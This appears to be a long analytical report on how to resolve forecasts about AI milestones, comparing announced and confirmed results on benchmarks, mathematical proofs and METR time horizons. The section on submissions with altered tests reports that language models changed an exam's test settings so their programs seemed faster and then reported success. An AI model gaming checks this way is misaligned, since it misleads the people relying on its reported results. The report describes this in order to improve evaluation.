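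The Clay Institute's rules are an extreme version of level 5. The institute considers a solution only after the proof has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. A proof that appears in a journal in December 2026 can't win the prize before December 2028. A forecast of "an AI solves a Millennium problem by the end of 2026" would need a confirmation window of more than two years if it relied on Clay's decision. If the standard were level 4, a few months would probably be enough.

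The level of evidence required also depends on the question. In the three-part exam example, the "announced" question resolves at level 1, while the other two need level 4.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
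| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. The choice of harness affected the score far more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

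Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had known for weeks how much the harness mattered. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol did about three times as well with OpenAI's own harness.

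ARC Prize ran both tests, so 62.7% and 99.9% are confirmed. It prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models because every model gets the same minimal interface, and it expects a future general AI to succeed under those conditions. But the adapter result matters more to someone who wants to know what people can do with Astra, since customers have no reason to switch off features that help. ARC Prize now publishes both figures with labels.

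A forecast made before September that didn't specify a harness can be scored in two ways. Suppose someone gave a 30% chance that a model would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. If the adapter result counts, the forecast's Brier score is 0.49. If only the Standard harness counts and no model reaches 90% on it by the end of the year, the score is 0.09. The claim record can't settle which harness the forecaster meant, but it shows that 99.9% isn't the only result.

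### A different model and a bigger budget

The best-known gap between a reported and a confirmed score is for OpenAI's model o3. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can mark. The previous best was 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested the newly released public version of o3 and found that it solved about 10%.

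The two tests differed in several ways. OpenAI had let the model use much more compute in December, the public version was a different model, and Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems. These differences don't show that OpenAI's figure was false. But many readers took the December announcement as a description of the product they would get, when it was about a model that outsiders couldn't use, running on a budget that few could afford.

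Forecasts then drew on the reported figure. The survey that Epoch AI analysed gave participants a best FrontierMath score of 2%, or 24% after o3, and asked for the best score at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%, so using the higher starting point did not visibly reduce accuracy. But the starting point does affect how fast progress appears to have been. Going from 24% to 40.7% is a rise of about 70% in a year, while going from Epoch's 10% is a fourfold increase, part of which comes from the different problems. Anyone who extrapolates from old scores should check whether they all come from the same kind of test.

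Each record should include the model's version, the date of the test and the compute budget, not just a name such as "o3". A later test of another version should get its own record instead of replacing the first.

### Questions with wrong answers

The benchmark itself can also be flawed. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems and grades each solution by running tests on the code. Epoch AI relied on estimates that 5–10% of the problems were flawed, and doubted that these flaws explained why the best score at the end of 2025 was only 80.9%.

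OpenAI's February 2026 audit makes that doubt hard to maintain. Of the 138 problems that models often failed, it found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that always wrote correct code could therefore score as little as 84%. It could do better only if its code happened to match what the faulty tests required, or if it had seen the expected solution in training. OpenAI found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems.

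So the forecasters in the survey, whose median for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, may have judged the models' ability roughly correctly but misjudged how well the test would measure it. Their forecast still scores as a miss because the question was about the benchmark score. A forecaster who gave a high probability to "at least 90% on SWE-bench Verified" was partly betting on whether correct code would pass the tests.

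FrontierMath had a similar problem. Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Where the answer key was wrong, a correct answer would have been marked wrong. OpenAI claims that Astra scored 98% on the corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest part, but a forecaster who made a prediction about FrontierMath in 2025 was predicting results on the original version. If her question didn't name a version, the claim record at least shows that there are two.

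### When the claimant marks the exam

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), human judges mark written proofs, so the score depends on who marks them. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. IMO coordinators had marked the proofs from Google's Gemini Deep Think. OpenAI had recruited three former medallists to mark its model's proofs, and it published the proofs.

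The two identical scores therefore belong at different levels. Google's had reached level 4 when the company announced it, while OpenAI's was at level 3. The difference matters because the gold cutoff that year was exactly 35, as the AI Forecast Ledger notes. Either model would have dropped to silver if a stricter marker had taken off a single point.

OpenAI's markers may have been as strict as the official ones, and anyone could read the proofs and object. But a company that pays for the marking can decide not to announce a disappointing mark. The IMO's coordinators can't prevent that either, unless the company has to register before the contest. A question about an olympiad should therefore require marking by the organisers or by people the question's author has named.

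### What a computer-checked proof settles

The number of attempts matters a great deal for an exam score, but a mathematical proof that an AI finds on its ten-thousandth attempt is as valid as one it finds on its first. An outsider can also check a proof without access to the model. Attempts and compute matter for a proof only if the question limits them.

Many AI proofs are now written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks them, starting from a few basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others.

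The most thorough check so far took place in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, is about the positions of the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude, consisting of 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that they had "full confidence" in it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established.

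- The statement in the code really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version of it.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had tried it.
- The code proves this statement and not a similar but easier one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, some of them written by third parties.

The checkers worked on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a separate log. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he confirmed that all 175,187 modules compile and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because someone could, deliberately or by mistake, add an axiom that assumes what the proof is supposed to show.

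This settles whether the theorem is true about as firmly as anything can, but it doesn't show that a written proof published alongside the code is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a proof that wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The wrong factorisation gives −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. Astra used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change, so Lean accepted a valid proof of the theorem even though the proof they had supplied was wrong.

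Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this sort in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of a function than appear in the result, but the closest Lean theorem needs five more. The Lean version therefore proves less than the paper asserts, and it uses a different argument. Another estimate in the paper differs from its Lean counterpart in both the bound and the method. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean check provides no evidence that the paper is right, but they don't claim that it is wrong.

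According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That could well be true, and Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. But if the proofs are distinct, the code doesn't verify the one in the paper, which mathematicians would have to check by hand. The claim record therefore needs two entries for such a result, one for the theorem and one for the written proof.

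| Claim (2026) | Theorem | Written proof |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes flow can break down if an outside force acts on it (OpenAI, 8 September) | Level 4 | Level 3: public, 166 pages |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI, 26 October) | Level 4 | Level 1: 1,147 pages, unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, 20 November) | Level 4 | Level 1: over 250,000 pages, unpublished |
| Navier–Stokes flow can break down without a force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November) | Level 2 | Level 2: data file missing |

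The evidence at level 4 is uneven. Many independent runs support the Riemann hypothesis proof, while the evidence for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is mainly the opinion of critics who had gone through the code, plus a cautious remark from the Clay Institute that the problem had "apparently been settled". UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying the BBC, reports that people have verified the Navier–Stokes theorem with less confidence than the Riemann proof. On 22 November, Clay still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved.

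### What Lean cannot check

Headlines tend to be broader than the theorems they report. Solving the Millennium problem about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, requires proving both that the theory exists and that it predicts no massless particles. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that OpenAI's proof covers only existence, so a forecast that an AI would solve the Yang–Mills problem by the end of 2026 should not resolve Yes because of it. For Navier–Stokes, the resolution depends on the question's wording. OpenAI's proof needs an outside force on the fluid, such as stirring. Clay's official statement of the problem allows this, so a question about the official problem could resolve Yes, but a question about unforced flow could not.

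Lean can't show who found a proof, either. Port writes in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that Alpöge proposed the original strategy for the Riemann hypothesis and worked with Claude for about six weeks, during which the AI contributed several surprising and crucial steps. A strict resolver would say this doesn't fulfil a forecast that "an AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis", because a mathematician led the work, at least at first, while a lenient one would point out that he couldn't have done it without Claude. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result fits the forecast better, since Port says the mathematicians only coordinated the agents. But this account comes from the company, and Buckmaster has asked whether the agents drew on his unpublished drafts, which OpenAI denies. The claim that an AI found the theorem unaided is therefore still only reported, even though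 the theorem itself is confirmed.

People also have to judge whether a result is new. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which AI companies now use to test their systems. In January 2026, OpenAI and the start-up Harmonic said that their systems had solved one of them, but according to TechSpot, some mathematicians thought the solution resembled earlier human work. Someone has to search the literature to settle whether it was new, and the record needs a field for who did the search.

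People also disagree about whether a correct proof that nobody understands counts as a solution. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that it doesn't, because mathematicians need a proof they can follow and use in other work. They have a good point about the purpose of mathematics, but for a forecast it is much easier to ask whether an AI will produce a valid Lean proof of a named statement, and to ask separately whether mathematicians will publish an explanation of it. The two questions can have different answers. The members of the Yang–Mills committee accepted the Lean code but said they don't claim to fully understand the written proof.

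### How often reports survive a check

The four Millennium claims in the table give forecasters a small sample for judging how often newly announced results hold up. Three of the theorems have passed an outside check, none has failed, and one is still awaiting a check. The wait was one day for the Riemann hypothesis and fifteen days for Yang–Mills.

Three out of three is weak evidence that a high share of such claims are true. If only 37% were true, three in a row would still pass about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). All three came with Lean code, which companies can run before they announce a result, so a failure would have been surprising. The rate for proofs without Lean code could be much lower. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the others could contain errors. To estimate the rate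 for the manuscripts without Lean proofs, mathematicians would need to check a random sample of them and publish the failures too.

Saying that a benchmark claim "survived" can mean either that the reported score was reproduced or that the milestone was still met. When Epoch tested o3, it did not reproduce the reported score of about 25%. Whether o3 still met a given milestone depends on that milestone's threshold.

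| Milestone for o3 on FrontierMath | OpenAI's figure, about 25% | Epoch's figure, about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | Yes | Yes |
| At least 20% | Yes | No |
| At least 30% | No | No |

Only the answer for the middle milestone changes. A claim that clears the threshold by a wide margin can lose many points and still meet it, whereas the olympiad models had no margin. A useful confirmation rate would therefore count confirmed milestones rather than confirmed scores, with separate rates for narrow and wide margins.

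The cases in this section can't supply such a rate, because they were chosen for the interesting results that checking produced. Routine scores that a second test reproduced rarely get written about. Collecting only the claims that someone has checked isn't enough either. Suppose a record keeper lists 40 announcements and finds that outsiders tested 10 of them and confirmed 8. The rate among the tested claims is 80%, but the rate among all 40 could be anything from 20%, if every untested claim is false, to 95%, if every one is true.

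Outside tests also miss successes. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the final result on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch notes that two rival models might have done better if anyone had tested them. The best confirmed score is only a lower limit on what models could do by the deadline, and a model may have reached a milestone just above it without anyone knowing.

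To measure a confirmation rate properly, the record keeper has to record every claim on the day it is announced, before anyone knows whether it will be confirmed. The denominator has to include the claims that nobody ever checks.

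## Worked case: a model tops an engineering exam

This case uses a real engineering exam, unlike the invented one in the earlier examples. Anthropic gives a two-hour take-home exam to applicants for its performance-engineering team, which makes programs run faster on AI chips. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announced that the new model had "scored higher than any human candidate ever" within the two-hour limit.

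In a footnote, Anthropic said it had used a method that "aggregates multiple 'tries' from the model and selects from among them". It also reported that, without a time limit, the model had "matched the best-ever human candidate" when it worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding tool. The model therefore beat that candidate only in the result selected from several attempts. Anthropic didn't give any scores or say how many attempts the model had made, which left the claim between the first and second levels of evidence.

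### What the exam measures

Anthropic released the exam in January 2026. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), a post by the exam's designer, Tristan Hume, is still the main source on its history. Candidates receive a slow program for an imaginary chip simulated in Python. They rewrite the program to finish in fewer clock cycles, the steps in which the chip works. The score is the number of cycles, so lower is better.

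sambhavg (2026), in *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*, explains the task in detail. The program takes 256 numbers through a tree of stored values that branches in two at every level. At each step it combines a number with the stored value, scrambles the result with a fixed formula, and goes left if the result is even and right if it is odd. Every number takes 16 steps. The public version of the starting program needs 147,734 cycles because it does one thing at a time, while the chip can do many things at once.

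Candidates have to work out what limits the program's speed. If the program fetches a stored value for each of the 256 numbers at each of the 16 steps, it makes 4,096 fetches. The chip can make two per cycle, so this takes at least 2,048 cycles. A candidate can only do better by noticing that the top of the tree holds very few values, so the program can fetch those once and then pick the right one by calculation.

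In *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, the independent engineer corsix calls the exam "an OK proxy" for a compiler engineer's work. The exam leaves out several well-known difficulties, since every instruction takes one cycle and the program never has to branch. Anthropic notes that it also doesn't test collaboration or communication. A top score is therefore a fairly narrow milestone and shouldn't resolve a forecast that AI will "outperform engineers".

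### The cycle counts

Hume published these results for Anthropic's models.

| Cycles | Model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in a special harness |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | An ordinary Claude Code session |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours in the harness |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
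| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness, after launch |

According to Hume, 1,790 cycles is about the best any human had achieved in two hours. The harness result of 1,579 is about 12% lower, so Anthropic's own figures support the November claim if several attempts are allowed, though the model only tied the best human result in an ordinary session.

The model may have needed a hint even to tie the best human. Hume describes watching an early version work in Claude Code for two hours. It passed the hiring threshold in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded that it couldn't get around a limit on memory access. Most human candidates reach the same conclusion. Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, and after more reasoning it found the trick and matched the best human by the end of the two hours. This was probably the session that produced the 1,790,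 though Hume doesn't say so.

The best human had help too, from heavy use of Claude 4, which the exam's rules allow. So the model tied with a person working with an older model. That makes the result more impressive as a measure of AI progress, but it doesn't show how the model compares with the best unaided candidate, whose score Hume doesn't give.

It is also unclear how many people the model beat. More than 1,000 candidates have taken the exam since early 2024. They had four hours until Hume shortened it to two, some time after he tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and he used the shorter version for several months. Most candidates therefore probably took the four-hour exam, which had a different starting program, so their cycle counts aren't comparable with the model's. "Any human candidate ever" could therefore refer to far fewer than 1,000 people.

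People with unlimited time still did better than any model in the table. Hume says the fastest human solution "substantially exceeds" Claude's best. This seems to conflict with the November footnote, in which the model matched the "best-ever" human without a time limit. Anthropic probably meant the best human within two hours, but a reader in November could easily have concluded that no human had ever done better.

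In November, The Decoder relayed Anthropic's statement that the model had outperformed every human candidate. Two months later, its article *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* reported that the model had matched the best ones. Both articles reflect what Anthropic had published, but someone resolving a question from press reports could have said Yes after the first and No after the second. VentureBeat's launch article had given both results and mentioned the selection from several attempts.

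### What outsiders can and can't check

Anyone can now run a program on the published simulator and count its cycles, but outsiders can't check Claude's scores this way because the public files contain only its cycle counts, not the programs it wrote. They also can't see how many attempts ran in parallel during the two hours or, most importantly, how the human candidates ranked. In its notes on the published exam, Anthropic (2026) lists the best human result as "??? cycles" and declines to say how much better it is than Claude's.

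Several outsiders have also given the exam to models themselves. In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, in three harnesses without internet access.

| Harness for Claude Opus 4.6 | Best cycle count | Programs tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve, which has the model modify earlier programs by fixed rules | 2,740 | 363 |
| CORAL with one agent, which decides for itself what to try | 1,350 | 56 |
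| CORAL with four agents that share notes | 1,103 | 596 |

The same model scores clearly below the best human result under the two-hour limit in the first harness, and clearly above it in the other two. However, these runs did not have that limit and continued until the scores stopped improving.

Individual programmers have also had mixed results. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, dmytro got Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 2,160 cycles in about half an hour for $3, but another two hours barely improved the score. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, matthewtejo reached 1,474 cycles by combining his own ideas with an AI's help. When he left Claude Code to work alone, it got stuck at around 2,700. He suspected Anthropic had used a better prompt or given the model better feedback.

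His experience doesn't refute the published 1,790, since he doesn't say which Claude model he used and he gave it little guidance. But it suggests that an "ordinary session" can mean very different things. None of these runs repeats Anthropic's test of Opus 4.5, so the November claim is still reported but not confirmed.

### Submissions with altered tests

Anthropic invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their code and apply for a job. On the first day, it received some submissions that supposedly took fewer than 1,300 cycles. Anthropic found that none of them were valid, because in each case a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier.

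Anthropic gives an example of how this can happen. The simulator can imitate a chip with several parallel cores, but the exam sets the number of cores to one. A model finds the feature and rewrites the program to use several cores. When the program doesn't get faster, the model looks for a bug, mistakes the setting for one and changes it. The cycle count falls, and the model reports success. The person who submits the program may not have noticed the change.

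Anthropic added a warning on 21 January, two days after it created the public files. It now asks people to run two commands before submitting. One shows whether the tests differ from the originals, and the other counts the cycles. According to corsix, the default tests are easy to cheat, but a human reviewer can easily spot the cheating.

The false scores weren't impossibly low. On 9 February, sambhavg published a solution that takes 1,218 cycles, with a full explanation. His method needs 65,536 operations, and the chip can do about 60 per cycle, so he calculated that it can't take fewer than about 1,092 cycles. But corsix describes ways to reduce the number of operations and says that fewer than 1,000 cycles is possible. A resolver who rejected every score below 1,092 would therefore reject some valid ones. Running the program against the original tests is much safer than judging whether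 a score looks too good.

Anthropic doesn't say how many submissions it received, so one can't calculate a general false-report rate. But record scores are probably false more often than ordinary ones. Suppose 200 people submit programs and ten of them altered the tests. If all ten score below 1,300 and no honest program does, the false-report rate is 5% overall and 100% among scores below 1,300. Milestone forecasts are usually about record scores, so a low rate across all submissions wouldn't show that the reports they depend on are reliable.

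### The public leaderboard

Programmers soon set up a leaderboard for the exam, which the investment firm Paradigm now hosts. The site lists 667 players and 14,165 runs on Paradigm. The leaderboard has no connection with Anthropic, and its rules prevent the most obvious forms of cheating. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* explains that a player's code runs only once, to generate the instructions for the chip. Paradigm's own software then simulates the chip and counts the cycles, so players can't improve their scores by altering the tests on their own computers.

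Paradigm runs each program on nine new sets of random numbers, called seeds, and counts only the worst result. Suppose a program does unusually well on one seed in ten. With one seed per submission, a player who used all ten submissions allowed each day would have a 65% chance of at least one lucky score (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With nine seeds, all nine would have to be lucky, which would happen about once in a billion submissions.

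The leaderboard also lists five results from AI models for comparison.

| Cycles | Model and tool | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | One prompt, four hours, maximum effort |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's own figure |
| 1,378 | Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | One prompt, three hours, maximum effort |
| 1,404 | GLM 5.2 in Opencode | Repeated improvement over 48 hours |
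| 1,990 | GLM 5.2 in Opencode | One prompt, three hours |

Paradigm warns that these results are "single data points under specific harness conditions, not guaranteed reproducible". Those conditions can change the outcome. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, did worse in three hours than the best human did in two, but comfortably beat that person when given 48 hours.

The 1,363 figure appears in Hume's post, in the paper by Qu and colleagues and on the leaderboard, but Anthropic is the source for all three. The paper calls it the best result known, although sambhavg had published his 1,218 two months earlier and Hume had said that people had done substantially better.

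Fable 5's score of 999 isn't good evidence about the November claim, because Fable 5 is a different model and had twice the exam's time limit. Detailed solutions were also on the web by 2026 and could have entered the training data of later models. This is much less of a concern for Opus 4.5's scores, because that model came out before Anthropic published the exam.

### One forecast under three wordings

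Suppose that in early 2025 someone gave a 60% chance that a model would beat every human candidate on this exam by 31 December 2025. The forecast's score depends on what the question required.

| What has to happen by 31 December 2025 | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A developer announces that its model has beaten every human candidate | Yes | 0.16 |
| A model strictly beats the best human in a single ordinary two-hour session | No | 0.36 |
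| Outsiders confirm that a model has beaten every human candidate | No | 0.36 |

The first outcome is clear because Anthropic made the announcement in November. The second depends on Hume's account, in which the ordinary session approximately matched the best human. A tie isn't a win, but "approximately" could also describe a narrow win, as it would if the best human had needed 1,800 cycles to the model's 1,790. Hume doesn't give the exact human score, so a resolver has to go by his description. The third outcome is No because outsiders didn't have the exam until January.

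A careful forecaster would have given the three questions different probabilities. She could have known in advance that outsiders were unlikely to confirm anything by the deadline because the exam was private. If she had given the third question 5%, she would have scored 0.0025 on it. That would have been a good forecast about Anthropic's openness, but no evidence of how well she understood AI.

### What six more months would change

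Now suppose all three questions have a six-month confirmation window, so evidence published by 30 June 2026 counts. The first question still resolves Yes, and the third still resolves No because it requires the confirmation itself to happen by 31 December.

The window could have mattered for the second question. On 31 December, a resolver had only the footnote, which reported a tie without a time limit and gave no figures. By the end of January, the resolver also had Hume's account of a tie within two hours. The answer is still No and the Brier score is still 0.36, but the resolver has a much better reason for answering No.

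In the extra time, outsiders could also have given Opus 4.5 the published exam, let it work for two hours without hints, and compared its score with 1,790. If the question counted later runs of the same version, a clear win would have changed the answer to Yes and the Brier score to 0.16. The question would have needed a limit on the number of sessions. The test would also have been harder than the original, because the model would have started from a program about eight times slower than the one in the two-hour exam, which took 18,532 cycles.

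Qu and colleagues published their result of 1,103 in April, well within the six months, but it wouldn't count because they used a model that Anthropic hadn't released by the deadline.

Suppose a fourth wording allows any number of parallel attempts within the two hours but requires outside confirmation by 30 June. Anthropic's figures suggest that the true answer is Yes, which would give the 60% forecast a score of 0.16. But outsiders can't confirm this without Claude's programs and the candidates' scores, so the question resolves No and the forecaster gets 0.36. A six-year window would give the same result unless Anthropic released more evidence. The question's author could have avoided this by asking Anthropic beforehand to show the programs and scores to an independent examiner in confidence. The examiner could then have confirmed the result without publishing anyone's score.

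## Worked case: agents that work for many hours

Developers also announce hours of work as an achievement, whereas the two hours in the engineering exam were only a time limit. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported that the company had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" on complex tasks. Soon afterwards METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, gave the model a time horizon of about 113 minutes. The table that METR (2026) published the following January lists 122 minutes, with a 95% interval from 59 to 252 minutes.

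The two organisations report figures that differ by a factor of about 15, but they measured different things. "The agent works for N hours" has at least four possible meanings.

| Quantity | What N stands for | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | How long the agent keeps going | More than 30 hours |
| Running time with a correct product | How long it keeps going on a job that it finishes correctly | No checked figure |
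| 50% time horizon | How long people need for tasks that it completes half the time | 2 hours 2 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | How long people need for tasks that it completes four times in five | 21 minutes |

### Why 30 hours and two hours can both be right

An agent's running time is a poor measure of how hard its work was. A program that sends a model one request an hour will run for 30 hours even if the model accomplishes nothing. A time horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need well under an hour for a task that takes a person two hours.

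An agent can also run for a long time on work made up of many small pieces. METR gives the example of 1,000 maths problems that each take a person an hour. It counts them as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work. An agent that wrote a large application one simple screen at a time could run for 30 hours without doing any piece of work that takes a person more than two hours.

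An agent can also run for much less time than its time horizon. In *AgentTime* (2026), a study of how well agents predict their own running time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of how complex the programming task was. METR's lowest estimate of Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours, so Sol usually runs for less than a twentieth of its horizon, whereas Sonnet 4.5 ran for about 15 times its own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes in the *AgentTime* tests, and its first-try accuracy was 96.8%, compared with 82.0% for Sol. Perhaps Opus 5 did better because it worked for longer, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell.

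Anthropic's sentence describes the model's focus but doesn't mention whether it finished anything. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, went further and reported that the model had run for 30 hours while building an entire application. A customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement credited it with "30+ hours of autonomous coding". These are three different claims, so each needs its own record. None comes with the code, the number of runs or an outside check, so all three are still at the first level of evidence.

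Suppose someone had given a 20% chance that an AI agent would "work for 24 hours on its own" by the end of 2025. If running time counts and a developer's report is enough, the answer is Yes and the Brier score is 0.64. If either time horizon is used instead, the answer is No and the score is 0.04. If running time counts only when the product is correct, a resolver would first have to find someone who had tested the application.

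Mixing up the quantities also distorts the apparent rate of progress. Nolan compared the 30 hours with seven for Claude Opus 4, released four months earlier, a more than fourfold increase. In METR's original series, the 50% horizon rose about 40% over the same period, from 86 minutes for Opus 4 to 122 for Sonnet 4.5.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks but still calculates the horizon in the same four steps.

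METR measures how long a task takes people by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four counts as two hours. The participants don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knew the code might be much faster. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length. This matters most for the hardest tasks. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

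METR runs the model in a harness and has it attempt each task several times, currently six. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.

**Fitting a curve.** Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. In a post on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) describes this with a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

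where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 1/2. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that 16 variants of one puzzle count as much as four unrelated tasks. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

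METR uses a bootstrap to find the interval around a fitted horizon. It draws families at random from its list of around 80 task families, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, and fits the curve again. METR repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval. The interval shows how much the result depends on which tasks METR included, but doesn't account for error in the human times.

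The formula also helps in assessing Anthropic's claim. Sonnet 4.5's horizons of 122 and 21 minutes imply that β is about 0.79, so its chance of success on a task that takes a person 30 hours is 1 / (1 + (1,800/122)^0.79), or about 11%. This figure is rough because it extends the curve to tasks longer than nearly all of METR's. But METR's result is consistent with Sonnet 4.5 finishing such a project about once in nine attempts, and Anthropic could have seen one of those successes.

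The intervals understate how noisy the human task times are. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks probably rank as the longest partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

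METR doesn't make the models, so its results count as confirmed. Outsiders can also check part of its work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduces METR's best-known chart from its public data and proposes new estimates with different statistical models. But only 34 of the 228 tasks are public, so nobody outside METR can repeat the whole test on a new model.

### Did Claude Opus 4.5 reach five hours?

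Suppose the question is whether Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of at least five hours (300 minutes). METR's answer has changed since it first measured the model in late 2025.

| Version | 50% horizon | 95% interval | At least 300 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 2025 | 289 minutes | 109–1,225 | No |
| Larger task suite, 29 January 2026 | 320 minutes | 170–729 | Yes |
| Corrected calculation, 3 March 2026 | 256 minutes if the full 20% cut applies | Not restated here | No if the cut exceeds 6.25% |

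The January change came mainly from changes to the tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also switched the software it uses to run the tests, which can affect some models' results. On the old tasks, the switch lowered Opus 4.5's result only from 289 to 270 minutes, but raised Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164.

The March change removed a mistaken penalty on steep curves from METR's software. The penalty had made every fitted curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the horizon came out too long. METR says the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and it charts the change for each model. Opus 4.5's horizon falls back below five hours if the fix lowered it by more than 6.25%. A resolver should calculate the exact value from METR's public data and code.

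The answer could therefore depend on the length of the confirmation window. If the deadline was 31 December 2025 and there was no window, the figure is 289 minutes and the answer is No. With a 30-day window, which ends on 30 January, the answer is Yes because METR published a figure of 320 minutes on 29 January. A 90-day window also includes the March correction. The model is the same in each case, but a 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 if the answer is No and 0.16 if it is Yes.

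### How much the evidence changed

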